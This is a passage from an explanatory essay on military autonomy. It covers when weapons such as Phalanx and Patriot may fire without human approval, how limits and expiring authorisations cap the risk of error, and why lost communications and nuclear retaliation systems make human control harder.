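Whoever wins, a supplier's ban is a limited safeguard because it covers only that company's products, and the government can buy from another. It also does little to keep people from deferring to a model's advice. ARI cites reports that Claude was used in Maven during the war with Iran. In that system, it could help officers choose targets without making any weapon autonomous. But a developer may know better than its customer how a model fails. Requiring developers to disclose those failures to the Pentagon and Congress would use that knowledge without letting a company decide how the armed forces fight.

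### When is delegation justified?

Some weapons have to fire without waiting for a person. The Phalanx gun, which defends ships at close range, and the Aegis and Patriot systems have been able to do so under set conditions for decades. When a crew has only seconds to respond to a missile, requiring human approval for every shot could lead to the loss of the ship and everyone aboard. Shooting down a missile also doesn't kill anyone.

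That argument applies only to a narrow set of targets, not to every defensive weapon. The Patriot batteries were defending troops when they shot down friendly aircraft. A captain can limit automatic fire by the target's speed and height, restrict it to one direction, and forbid it against boats or aircraft with people aboard. The captain can also limit the number of shots, which caps the harm if the sensors are wrong.

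Two pieces of malware show how much built-in limits can matter. Stuxnet, built to damage Iranian centrifuges, infected computers in 150 countries, but according to CNAS its safeguards prevented collateral damage. NotPetya, which Russia aimed at Ukraine in 2017, had no such safeguards and caused $10 billion in damage worldwide.

The length of an authorisation matters because small risks add up. Suppose a weapon has a 1 in 1,000 chance of firing wrongly in any hour. The chance that it does so at least once is about 0.2 percent over two hours, but 51 percent over 30 days. An authorisation that expires after a few hours makes the captain reconsider whether the threat justifies the risk. This could fail if renewal became automatic, so a commander might require a fresh reason each time.

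The crew must also be able to stop the weapon, and must know which setting it is in, as the second Patriot accident showed. An off switch is easy to provide on a ship, where the operators are next to the weapon. A drone that has flown beyond radio range is much harder to recall. ARI considers lost communications the strongest military argument for autonomy, but also one of the most dangerous conditions for it, because nobody can correct a mistake. The Pentagon's directive partly addresses this problem by requiring weapons to finish their attacks within the time and area that their commanders intended, and otherwise to stop or request further instructions. A drone that cannot finish within those limits and has lost contact should therefore stop.

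A machine for nuclear retaliation cannot follow that rule, because its purpose is to act when nobody can give it instructions. Its owner could limit its targets and switch it on only in a crisis. But if its sensors were wrong after contact failed, nobody in the capital could stop it. With Perimeter, the officer in the bunker could still refuse to launch.
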